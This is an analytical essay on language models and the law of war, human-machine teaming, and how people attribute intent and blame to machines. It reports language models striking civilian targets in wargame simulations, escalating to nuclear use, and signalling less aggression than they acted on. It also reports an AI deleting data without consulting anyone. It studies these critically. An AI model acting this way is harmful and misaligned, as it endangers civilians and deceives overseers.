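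Software can replace the weighing with a number. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) simulated a set of wars and gave a fixed casualty figure to each type of civilian or dual-use target (one that serves both civilians and armed forces). Each figure is the average of three historical attacks, such as 5 for a bridge on a supply route and 210 for a hospital. He cautions that the figures ignore population density, warnings and the time of day. These omissions matter little for comparing language models, which is how he uses the figures, but a commander who relied on such a figure would be skipping most of the judgement.

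### Three obstacles to following the law

In *LAWS and the Law* (2024), written at the US Military Academy at West Point, Schieman argues that following the laws of war is harder than it looks. One of the paper's three reasons is that the rules vary. Some are as specific as a computer command and others as general as "treat people with respect", and some forbid things while others permit them.

The laws of war also use words that have no fixed meaning. For example, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. What this rule demands depends almost entirely on the word "reasonable", which different communities may use differently.

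The remaining obstacle is that nobody can apply a rule in isolation. Lawyers read a 1907 ban on killing enemies "treacherously" as a ban on assassination, which a newcomer would not guess from its text. Schieman also describes rules of engagement that let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles that appeared to be giving medical care, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons. The treaties protect medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. To reconcile these rules with the treaties, a soldier has to consider the treaties, their purpose and the local circumstances together.

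Schieman, writing when ChatGPT was new, accepts that machines may overcome these obstacles, perhaps sooner than we expect. Later tests of language models suggest that the variety of rules is now the smallest of the three obstacles. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American sources on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The topics range from the use of force to the financial disclosures of senior officers. Guessing would score about 33 per cent, while the models' average scores ran from 81.1 per cent for Mistral 7B, a small model, to 95.4 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0.

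These questions test whether a model knows the rules more than whether it can apply them. In one, an attack will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that it may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can choose this without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Scores were much lower in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), where models had to reason through scenarios in human rights law, a neighbouring field, and propose remedies. Overall scores ranged from 0.339 to 0.577, but the study is a pilot and its scores are not directly comparable with those on multiple-choice questions.

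### Applying the law in a scenario

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios adapted from conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. Each model recommended a course of action. Military lawyers wrote checklists for legal principles such as proportionality, and three language models used the checklists to score the answers.

| Model | Legal constraints it identified (%) | Compliant decisions (%) | Scenarios refused (%) |
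|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4 | 92.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1 | 88.5 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5 | 85.0 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3 | 82.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 75.4 | 79.0 | 2.9 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 70.1 | 75.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.2 | 38.5 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 28.7 | 35.0 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.4 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

The three judges were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, and two of them also ranked first and second. The order at the top is therefore less reliable than the large gap between the big models and the three small ones at the bottom.

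Models still have trouble applying vague standards such as proportionality. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of all violations, more than any other kind, and even the strongest models sometimes misjudged proportionality when an attack had several competing objectives. The small models made cruder mistakes, often approving strikes on hospitals without mentioning the hospitals' protected status.

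Reasoning over the whole situation also remains difficult for language models. Claude Opus 4.6's score for tactical quality fell from 0.94 in open country to 0.80 in cities, and DeepSeek's fell from 0.85 to 0.64. Li and colleagues attribute the drops to the need to weigh manoeuvre, civilians and protected buildings at the same time.

The small models matter most for the drone on the road, because a machine that has lost its link can use only its onboard computer. Li and colleagues ran them on a gaming laptop, where the models averaged about 17 to 31 seconds per decision. Compressing the models to save memory made them somewhat faster but much less likely to comply with the law. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent.

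A model may also fail to apply a rule that it can state. Most models refuse direct requests to break the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises an experiment with 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of the law of war, in which most of the eight models refused over 90 per cent of the time. Drinkall's simulations were less direct. In each of 90 runs, a single model played six countries for 14 turns, and each country could choose three actions a turn from a list of 30. Five of the 30 were strikes on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

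GPT-4o, which shared the top score in *ARMOR 2025*, chose at least one of these strikes in about a third of its runs. Gemini-2.5 did so in 16.7 per cent of runs and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7 per cent. Such strikes were a small fraction of the roughly 250 choices in a run, and GPT-4o averaged 1.5 per run. But the list named the targets plainly, so a failure to recognise them does not explain the strikes. By Drinkall's fixed casualty figures, the expected harm per strike on a civilian or dual-use target also rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, which a test made of single questions would have missed.

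### Nuclear crises between language models

A planner also has to judge the intentions of enemy commanders, who may be trying to mislead it. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simulated conflicts, but those models are now several generations old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a more recent test in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

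On every turn, each side assessed the situation and its opponent in writing, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved simultaneously. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and an accident rule sometimes raised a nuclear-level action one to three steps above the one the player had chosen.

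At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options that conceded something. The rules may partly explain this, because they gave territory to the side that escalated more. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a less severe choice. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

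Payne claims that the models "spontaneously attempt deception". At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but at middle levels 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Payne interprets this as building trust in order to exploit it, but the game's design makes that hard to establish. Every player had to enter a signal and an action separately, so the opportunity to deceive was built into the game. According to Payne's description of the turn order, the opponent also saw each signal only on the following turn, when the action was visible too. A false signal could therefore affect a player's reputation, but it could not mislead anyone about the move it accompanied. One of Payne's main examples is a devastating strike by GPT-5.2 on the final turn of a game, after a long show of restraint. But GPT-5.2 had signalled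 the same level of attack that it chose, and the accident rule made the strike worse than announced.

Payne also credits the models with a rich "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others believe and intend. The prompts asked for such reasoning, so it does not show that the models would do it unasked. Their forecasts are better evidence because they can be wrong. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on a scale that goes up to 1,000, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. This looks like a real ability, though it would be more impressive if the models also beat the simple rule of predicting that every opponent would repeat its last move. Under deadlines, some forecasts failed badly. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, then predicted only another threat.

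A sceptic might say the models were reproducing strategic texts. Their training data includes much Cold War writing, and Payne loosely modelled the two states on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. When Gemini wrote that it projected "an image of unpredictable bravado", it was playing a leader whose profile included the words "unpredictable" and "intuitive with bravado".

Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style, and that models with identical instructions behaved very differently. He adds that models imitating the Cold War should have handled crises carefully and ended them without using nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that the profiles did not determine how the models played, but different models could still have learned different lessons from the same books. Learning from books also doesn't rule out understanding, since cadets learn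 about deterrence that way too. A more informative test would be to change the game so that the textbook move loses, for instance by taking territory from whoever escalates, and see whether the models adapt.

### Is reliable performance enough?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in a 2009 book, which Schieman discusses, that a lawful machine need only be better than the soldiers it replaces, not perfect. He cited a US Army survey of soldiers returning from Iraq that found permissive attitudes towards abuse and torture. A machine would feel no fear or anger, and its designers could make it more cautious about harming civilians. On this argument, whether the machine understands the law does not matter, at least for the people it might kill. If drones that understood nothing committed fewer unlawful killings than soldiers do, the soldiers' understanding of the law would be a strange reason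 to prefer them.

Schieman has some sympathy with this but doubts that reliability would carry over to unfamiliar cases. Suppose engineers train a drone on records of lawful strikes. It might learn never to target civilians, or it might learn not to target them in circumstances like those in the records. The two rules would give different results only in cases the records do not cover, and nobody can read the network to find out which one it learned.

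Language models complicate this argument because, unlike the drone that Schieman imagines, they can state the categorical rule on request. GPT-4o's civilian strikes suggest that a model is not always guided by the rule it can state. Conversely, some of the lawful plans in Li and colleagues' tests probably came from models that had not mentioned the law, since every model scored higher for complying with the law than for identifying the relevant constraint.

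A defender of reliability can answer that engineers should test machines on unfamiliar cases, as Chen and colleagues did by holding back whole flight programs, and that soldiers misjudge new situations too. This is persuasive for narrow tasks, such as shooting down missiles over open sea, where testers can anticipate most of what the weapon will meet, but much less so for a road with people on it. The crew of a water truck might see the drone, park across both lanes, climb down and lay their jackets on the ground. A drone that is right 99 times out of 100 on ordinary traffic has no track record with scenes like this, and with its link down it cannot refer the decision to an operator. Its designers could program it to hold fire in unfamiliar scenes, but only if it can recognize them.

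## Can a machine be a teammate?

A drone that cannot make sense of an unfamiliar scene might still do useful work beside people who can. Suppose the radio link holds this time, and the commander assigns the drone and an infantry squad to close the road together. The drone watches the bend, while a sergeant and her squad watch a ford two miles to the south. Military writers would call this a human-machine team. Whether the drone is a member of the team or a piece of its equipment depends on what acting together requires.

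### Closing a road together

Two strangers on a crowded pavement can predict each other's steps and avoid a collision, but they are not walking together. Michael Bratman, whose theory of intention engineers borrowed for the BDI design, explains the difference by what each person intends. On his account, which *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* discusses, two people walking together each intend that they do so through both their intentions. Each keeps this intention only while the other does. They adjust to each other as they go, their detailed plans fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between them.

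Engineers could build and test a functional version of most of these conditions. A drone that shares the goal of closing the road should stop hunting for trucks once the squad has blocked the ford and nothing can reach the bend. It should fly south if the squad's machine gun jams. If the squad plans to leave by the bend, the drone should reject any plan that would put a crater there.

Common knowledge is harder, because the drone would need some record of what the squad intends and of what the squad believes about the drone. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, report that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, with questionnaires and rating scales. The machine's part in that understanding still has no agreed definition and no measure.

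Bratman's account does not fit an army very well, even one without machines. Smith (2014) notes that it covers only groups that have a fixed membership, belong to no legal institution, and give no member authority over another. None of this is true of a rifle squad. A drone could therefore meet all of Bratman's conditions and we would still not know whose orders it should take.

### Who can be let down?

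Some philosophers think acting together also creates obligations. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) argues that the parties have a joint commitment, so they have obligations to one another and need one another's agreement to leave early. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, such a commitment entitles each partner to rebuke the other for not playing their role properly. Bratman accepts that these obligations are common but denies that shared intention requires them.

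Suppose the sergeant pulls her squad out an hour early without telling the drone. She may have wronged the commander, and any soldiers relying on the road being closed, but it is hard to see how she has wronged the drone, unless it has interests of its own. If the drone flies home early instead, she can rebuke it, but a rebuke makes sense only if its target can accept that it has let her down. Engineers could program the drone to ask before it leaves and to send a complaint when the squad leaves early. That would reproduce the useful behaviour that obligations produce in people without giving the drone any obligations.

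A defender of machine teammates can reply that Gilbert does not regard these obligations as moral ones, and that companies make binding contracts without having feelings. The comparison is partly fair, but a company has directors who can keep or break its contracts, and assets that a court can seize. Only the people who certified and sent the drone stand behind its undertaking to watch the bend. The sergeant can hold those people to it, but then the promise is theirs and the drone is their means of keeping it.

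Strictly requiring teammates to share goals would also exclude some human soldiers. A conscript may not care whether the road stays closed, but his squad can still blame him for leaving his post. Membership of a squad seems to depend more on being answerable to the others than on sharing their goals, and engineers cannot reproduce that answerability in a machine.

### Trusting its record and trusting its word

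Whether or not the drone belongs to the team, the sergeant has to decide how much to rely on it. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) draws on Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman's research into the words people use for trust. Malle and Ullman found that these words fall into four groups, which they label reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. Reliability and capability make up performance trust, and sincerity and ethics make up moral trust. People usually look for both in one another but care more about performance with machines.

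A machine can deserve one kind of trust without the other. Wood imagines a system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them but never checks for civilians. A second system might strike less reliably because its designers built in safeguards. The mission partly determines which system a soldier should trust, since peacekeepers may have no use for a drone that a regular unit would value for its lethality.

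Wood thinks even an opaque machine could earn three of the four kinds of trust. Repeated tests could show that it was capable and reliable. If it always held fire when targets were unclear, people might also reasonably call it ethical, though the word is somewhat awkward here. He has more trouble with sincerity, because it is unclear how an AI could be sincere at all, even if it gave all the right cues.

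Suppose the drone sends the squad a message that reads "I will hold the bend until you are clear." A soldier who said this would be making a promise, which would give her a new reason to stay. The drone's message may be accurate if the software generates it from the stored plan, but relying on an accurate message is still performance trust, like relying on a fuel gauge. Moral trust would mean relying on the drone to stay because it had promised. If the drone cannot make a promise, that trust is unfounded, and a sergeant who felt it might stop checking the drone's record, which is the evidence she does have.

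An engineer could build a drone that gives extra weight to any plan it has announced. The drone would then be more likely to follow a plan because it had announced it. This would make it more dependable, but not sincere in the sense of caring whether it misleads a human teammate. Wood suggests that a drone's safeguards can show that the people who deploy it sincerely respect the laws of war. It makes more sense to place moral trust in those people than in the drone.

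### Teammate, dog or subordinate

Three models of the relationship give different answers about authority and error.

| Model | Who holds authority | Who answers for error |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate | Not fixed, since roles can change during the task | Not specified |
| Animal and handler | The handler, who acts on an officer's orders but can refuse to release the machine | The handler |
| Subordinate under command | The commander, who leaves the method to the machine within limits | People in the chain of command, though it is less clear which of them |

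The teammate model comes in a weak and a strong version. Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021), in *From Tools to Teammates*, a paper for the Australian Army, expect autonomous systems to become "de facto team members" in a functional sense, because military results will depend on them as much as on soldiers. Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), in *What, Why and When*, adopt a much stricter definition, which requires humans and AI systems to depend on each other, share intentions and a picture of the situation, and adapt their roles as the work proceeds. They judged that even the "loyal wingman" aircraft that fly alongside a crewed jet were not yet true teammates by that standard.

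Both versions describe how work gets done but not who is in charge, which is harder to determine when roles change. If the drone and the squad swap positions at noon, an investigator may struggle to establish who was responsible for the bend at 12:05.

Wood assigns responsibility to the system's handler. He compares an opaque AI system to a combat assault dog, which may act against its handler's wishes even when highly trained. Dog owners often trust their animals without knowing much about animal psychology, and Wood concludes that familiarity matters more than transparency. He wants handlers to be present during training, try to trick the system, and help find faults after a mission. An officer may order a strike, but the handler must judge whether it would be lawful to let the machine carry it out. In the case of the lost link, the handler would answer for the decision to release the drone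 on that road for two hours, because she could not call it back.

Wood concedes that the analogy is imperfect. A dog makes mistakes out of fear or frenzy, while an AI system makes them because of bad data or enemy jamming, and a network can spread one system's mistake to many vehicles. A handler's instincts also transfer poorly to drones, because a dog about to bite usually shows it, while a drone about to mislabel a truck may look just like one about to label it correctly. A software update could also suddenly make months of familiarity out of date.

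Hepworth and colleagues prefer to treat the machine as a subordinate. They object to "meaningful human control", a popular standard for autonomous weapons, because they take it to require a person who can supervise the machine and intervene, and an enemy can jam the link needed to do so. Under "meaningful human command", a commander instead states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine works out the rest, as armies already expect of junior officers. They argue that people remain accountable throughout, but they also hold the whole military unit accountable. This is vaguer than Wood's answer, because an investigator cannot question a unit about its reasoning.

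Hepworth and colleagues assess six principles that armies apply to human subordinates and conclude that machines can satisfy five of them, at least in a functional or bounded sense: shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. They rule out the sixth, mutual trust, because a machine cannot trust its commander, even if the commander has confidence in it. In 2020, Robert Bunker had answered "yes and no" to four of the five. Hepworth and colleagues base their more favourable view partly on an invented story, which illustrates their idea but cannot show that a real machine could do the same.

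### A vehicle with a casualty aboard

In the story, a loitering munition hits an armoured vehicle and wounds a soldier nearby. He is unconscious and needs surgery, but enemy air defences make a helicopter too risky. The commander verbally orders an uncrewed ground vehicle to take him to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, where the enemy would probably see it. Another runs off-road under trees, with a moderate risk of detection. The last is well hidden but steep and slow.

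The commander chooses the route under the trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report if its exposure rises above the normal limits. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The vehicle then gives a "back brief", in which it repeats the mission, the route and the main constraints.

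On the way, the vehicle detects that it is raising more dust than expected. It slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, and tells the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7 per cent, so the vehicle asks for guidance, but the message fails because the vehicle has entered a radio dead zone. It takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the news when the vehicle is partway round and approves, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

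Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, and it probably was, since waiting by the tree could have killed the casualty. But the vehicle relaxed a limit because nobody was there to enforce it. An armed drone that did the same would have fewer limits on striking whenever it lost its link. A stranded ambulance has no safe option, whereas a drone can usually hold fire. A commander who lets both machines act on their own should therefore specify, for each limit, whether it still applies when the link fails.

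The happy ending also obscures who is responsible for errors. Suppose the soldier had died on the detour. The commander had accepted the risk of letting the vehicle act without direction, so on this model the commander should answer for the death, perhaps along with those who had certified the vehicle. Later approval would not change this, because the vehicle had already acted. The wounded soldier had not agreed to any of this, and any complaint that his comrades had put concealment ahead of his life would be against the people who gave the order.

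A back brief might have caught the problem earlier. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), writing for the US Army Research Laboratory, explain that human subordinates restate the mission in one briefing and describe their detailed plans, risks and needs in another, the back brief. Commanders use both briefings to correct misunderstandings and to judge whether a subordinate has thought the plan through. A machine that repeats its order has shown only that it stored the order. The commander would learn more by asking what it would do if a tree blocked the track and the radio was dead.

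### What people with military experience say

In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) surveyed employees of their own company, Sonalysts. They invited 13 people with military backgrounds and experience of command and control, and 12 completed the survey. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that an artificial teammate in a research simulator must have various features.

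| The artificial teammate must be able to | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Notify teammates of progress and changes | 4.67 |
| Accept guidance as conditions and priorities change | 4.50 |
| Acknowledge what teammates tell it | 4.25 |
| Warn teammates when it is likely to fail | 4.25 |
| Follow a chain of command | 4.25 |
| Monitor and report its own status accurately | 4.25 |

An officer would also want most of these from a good subordinate. The respondents disagreed most about whether humans and machines should have interchangeable roles. "Disagree" was the most common answer, though at least one respondent chose each point on the scale. One respondent wanted the machine to behave as much like a human teammate as possible, while another insisted that a human take part in any decision that could lead to injury or death.

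This is thin evidence about soldiers in general, because all 12 participants worked for one company, had little or no experience of autonomous agents, and were rating features that the researchers had proposed. A study of US military cadets by Lushenko and Sparrow, which Hepworth and colleagues cite, had a similar result. The cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where humans directed the machines than in one where machines directed the humans.

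Soldiers who work with robots can become attached to them. Wood quotes a 2009 press report about two members of bomb-disposal units. One brought a broken robot to a repair shop with tears in his eyes and asked the staff to put "Scooby-Doo" back together. The other ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a disabled robot. He may have been fond of the robot, or he may have expected to need it again. These two anecdotes don't show how common such behaviour was.

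This kind of attachment could lead to deaths, since armies buy such robots partly so they can lose machines instead of people. Wood's model makes the problem worse, because he wants handlers to spend months with a system and regard it as a collaborator, whether or not it is an agent. He suggests that a handler could bond with the software and treat each vehicle that carries it as expendable. That might work if the software survives elsewhere, but a soldier under fire sees the vehicle and may still try to save it.

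### Should armed forces drop the word "team"?

Rickli and colleagues show how little the word "team" can mean. In 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence described human-machine teaming as the "effective integration" of humans, AI and robotics into warfighting systems. A pilot who flies a drone with image-recognition software and drops a bomb from it fits that description, although the drone shares no plans and takes on no new role. If every such arrangement is a team, a buyer or commander learns nothing from the word. Some experts whom Rickli and colleagues cite would reserve it for humans.

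One argument for keeping the word "teammate" is that a machine team need not resemble a human one. A human-factors specialist whom Rickli and colleagues interviewed doubted that human teams were a useful standard for machines, because machines are too different from people. Calling a machine a teammate also reminds engineers that coordination has to run in both directions. A designer who thinks only of "users" might never ask whether the drone should receive an alert when the squad's gun jams. Wood adds that treating an unpredictable system as a tool like a hammer is risky, because people who do so may not watch it closely enough.

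These are good reasons to talk about teamwork when designing and testing the system, and "team" is a harmless name for the whole group of people and machines. "Teammate" is harder to defend because it suggests that the others owe the machine something. If the drone came down in the ford under fire, the sergeant should leave it there rather than risk soldiers to recover it.

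## Why do people see intent in machines, and whom do they then blame?

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked the students to write down what happened. One student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others described the shapes as living things, usually people, often with the large triangle as a bully chasing the other two.

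The students knew they were watching shapes, so their stories don't show that they believed a triangle could be angry. An operator who says the road drone "wanted" the truck may not mean it literally either, so how people describe machines isn't enough to establish what they believe about them.

### Saying that a robot wants something, and believing it

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) showed 106 people 34 series of photographs of a child-sized robot called iCub. For each series, participants moved a slider between a mechanical explanation of the robot's behaviour (0) and a mental one (100). The average answer was about 41, so people leaned slightly towards mechanical explanations. Even a score of 90 would be ambiguous, because someone might find "it wanted the ball" the handier explanation without thinking that iCub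 wants anything.

Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022) reviewed 155 studies in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*. People generally attributed mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans. Their attributions also depended on the robot's behaviour and appearance, and on their own age and motivation. But the findings often conflicted, partly because questionnaires gave different results from measurements of brain activity or non-verbal behaviour.

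*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) summarises two results by the communication researcher Jaime Banks, which show that whether people attribute a mind to a robot depends heavily on how they are asked. When a robot and a human behaved alike and gave the same cues, such as gaze and voice, people attributed mental states to them equally. When Banks asked directly whether a particular robot had a mind, about 60 per cent of people said no. Both results make sense if people use mental language to predict what the robot will do, as Dennett's intentional stance recommends, but withdraw it when asked whether they mean it literally.

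Stuart and Kneer tested whether people do withdraw it. They recruited Americans online and kept 513 who passed their checks. Each read a story in which "Jarvis" manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. In different versions, Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with AI. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in whether a dry season made many local people ill or heavy rain prevented any harm.

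Participants then rated four statements on a seven-point scale: that Jarvis knew the water would be polluted, "knew" it (in quotation marks), had information about it, and was aware of it. If people had been speaking figuratively about the robot, they should have preferred the quotation marks or the weaker "had information". They showed no such preference, and their answers about the robot did not differ significantly from those about the human or the company.

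Stuart and Kneer conclude that people were unwilling to treat the robot's knowledge as merely a metaphor. But half the participants had just read the sentence "Jarvis knows this", so their agreement may show only that they accepted the story. Participants could also agree with all four statements, so nobody had to choose between a literal and a figurative reading.

Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* reports a second experiment that partly answers the first of these worries. All 347 participants read that the robot was aware of a 20 per cent risk of pollution, but in one version the robot had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" and none of pollution or human health. Participants who read that version were much less willing to agree that the robot knew it was endangering people. They took into account whether the robot could understand the risk, rather than simply repeating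 the story. By the same reasoning, they might hesitate to say that the road drone knew it was endangering the bystander if its software had no category for people.

### Blame for the pilot, the drone and the robot farmer

In three surveys reported in *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2019), participants read about a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system that had to decide whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound. Launching would endanger a child's life, and cancelling would risk a terrorist attack. Seventy-two per cent of respondents were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, but only about half were comfortable making them about the autonomous drone.

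Those who were willing to judge the machines applied the same norms to all three agents. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reports the same finding in a summary of research on life-and-death decisions. But how much people blamed humans and machines depended on whether the agent had launched or cancelled the strike. Malle, Magar and Scheutz attribute this to the justifications people will accept. A pilot belongs to a chain of command, so she can say that her superiors approved the strike if she launches it, but may have to explain why she defied them if she cancels it. People less readily see a machine as part of a chain of command, even when armed forces have put it there. These comparisons exclude people who would not judge a machine morally, who made up about half the sample in the drone's case.

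In Stuart and Kneer's fertiliser story, blame depended most on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. Participants blamed the company about as much as the human, and the robot somewhat less. They also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm, which is the reverse of how people usually blame one another. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. They favour the explanation that people look for a human who is really responsible once there are victims, but can blame the robot without consequence when nobody gets hurt.

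The effect needs replicating. The 513 participants were spread over 12 versions of the story, so only about 43 people read each one. The drop in blame was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (*p* = .047) and not significant when it did not know (*p* = .078).

Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) found nearly the opposite in *How Humans Judge Machines*, which compares reactions to humans and machines across dozens of scenarios. They conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. In one scenario, a tsunami is approaching a town, and a politician or an algorithm can either save half the inhabitants for certain or try to save everyone with a 50 per cent chance of success. The decision-maker tries to save everyone and fails. Participants judged the algorithm more harshly than the politician, whom they seem to have given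 some credit for good intentions. Stuart and Kneer cite a similar result for cars, in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones for the same accident, especially when the harm was greater.

These findings may be compatible. The fertiliser story includes a farming company that chose to use the robot, so readers had someone else to blame. In the tsunami story, attention stays on whoever made the decision. A military strike resembles the fertiliser story because there is always a commander, but a news report that mentions only "an autonomous drone" would make it resemble the tsunami story.

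### Does blaming the machine let people off?

Kneer and Stuart also asked about the company that owned the robot. Participants judged the company more reckless, and its decision to use the robot more wrong, when the robot was unsophisticated. They also tended to blame the company more, though this difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = .055). The robot's sophistication accounted for roughly 2 per cent of the variation in blame for the company, compared with 13 per cent of the variation in blame for the robot.

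Kneer and Stuart interpret this as a sign that blame shifts from the owner to a sufficiently capable machine. But leaving the fields to a robot with no concept of human health is more careless than leaving them to a robot that has one. Participants could have blamed the first robot's owner more for that reason alone, without shifting any blame to either robot. Similarly, an army that fielded a drone unable to detect people would deserve more blame than one whose drone could detect them, whatever anyone thought of the drones' minds.

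Blame also depends on who carries out the harmful act. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes cases in which a human and an AI share responsibility for hacking into banks. When one only told the other to make money, and the other chose to do it by hacking, participants blamed the hacker more, whether human or AI, and thought the hacker better able to foresee the result. The commander of the road drone gave a similarly general order and left the drone to pick the truck. If the finding carries over, people would tend to blame the drone more than the commander, even though the commander gave the general order and decided to launch.

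A legal inquiry cannot leave the blame with a drone, which can neither pay compensation nor go to prison. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in civil cases involving generative AI and to divide the fault, in percentages, between the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the AI itself. Each participant judged two cases. Of the 190 who passed the checks on both, 36 per cent gave the AI some fault in at least one.

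One juror assigned 65 per cent of the fault to an AI system "because it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no separate fault in the company behind it. Others thought the AI's fault depended on what its deployer had allowed it to do. Blaming the AI was only weakly related to a general tendency to see minds in machines. It had a correlation of 0.12 with seeing everyday AI systems as capable of planning and self-control, and 0.11 with seeing them as capable of pain and pleasure. Neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

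Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors who had given the same answer the first time illustrate what could happen.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
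| Second juror's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved all of the AI's share of the blame to the deployer. The second increased everyone else's share in proportion. The third reduced the deployer's share and more than doubled the victim's. In 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or user took on part of the AI's share. In 27 per cent, the victim or user received a larger share than proportional scaling would have given them.

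This study is the best evidence here that blaming a machine can protect the organisation behind it, and it suggests that the organisation can stay protected even after people stop blaming the machine. After the strike on the road, people who first blamed the drone might ask what the bystander was doing there once they were told they could not blame the drone. The study does not show that this is common in military cases, where a soldier has a duty to obey and a bystander has usually done nothing to contribute to the harm.

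The way researchers ask about responsibility can also create a trade-off between blaming the AI and blaming people. Nguyen and colleagues' percentages had to add up to 100, so any fault given to the AI reduced the fault left for others. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) creates the same trade-off by using a single slider between a human employee and their human or AI partner. Kneer and Stuart used separate scales, so participants could blame both the robot and its owner fully. Separate scales are closer to ordinary moral thinking, since two people who plan a murder together do not each deserve half the blame.

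Nearly all these participants were civilians judging somebody else. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* instead had military cadets play drone operators, who decided whether to attack based on the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. It tested whether an AI's behaviour affected the cadets' decisions and their sense of agency, meaning the feeling of having caused a result oneself. Sense of agency matters because an operator who does not feel responsible may take less care, even if everyone else would blame him.

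### Reading goals into a machine saves time

Soldiers have more reasons than most people to see minds in machines. *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds* (Johnson, 2023) applies a theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, which attributes anthropomorphism to three causes. People know much more about humans than about other agents, so they try human explanations first. They also anthropomorphize more when they badly need to understand or predict something, and when they are lonely. All three causes apply to a soldier at an isolated post whose life depends on software that nobody around her can explain. Designers may encourage the tendency, because people more readily accept and cooperate with machines that seem human.

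Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval (2021), in *Mapping Meaning and Purpose in Human-Robot Teams*, argue that armed forces should make use of this tendency to see intent in machines. Soldiers and machines in combat have to coordinate quickly, with little time for messages. Suppose the sergeant at the ford sees the drone leave the bend and fly low along a track. She thinks "it's looking for another way round" and moves her squad to cover the gap. Working this out from the drone's coordinates and software settings would take far too long. Cappuccio and colleagues therefore want machines to recognise people's purposes and to behave in ways that immediately look purposeful to people. They think suppressing anthropomorphism entirely would be neither possible nor convenient.

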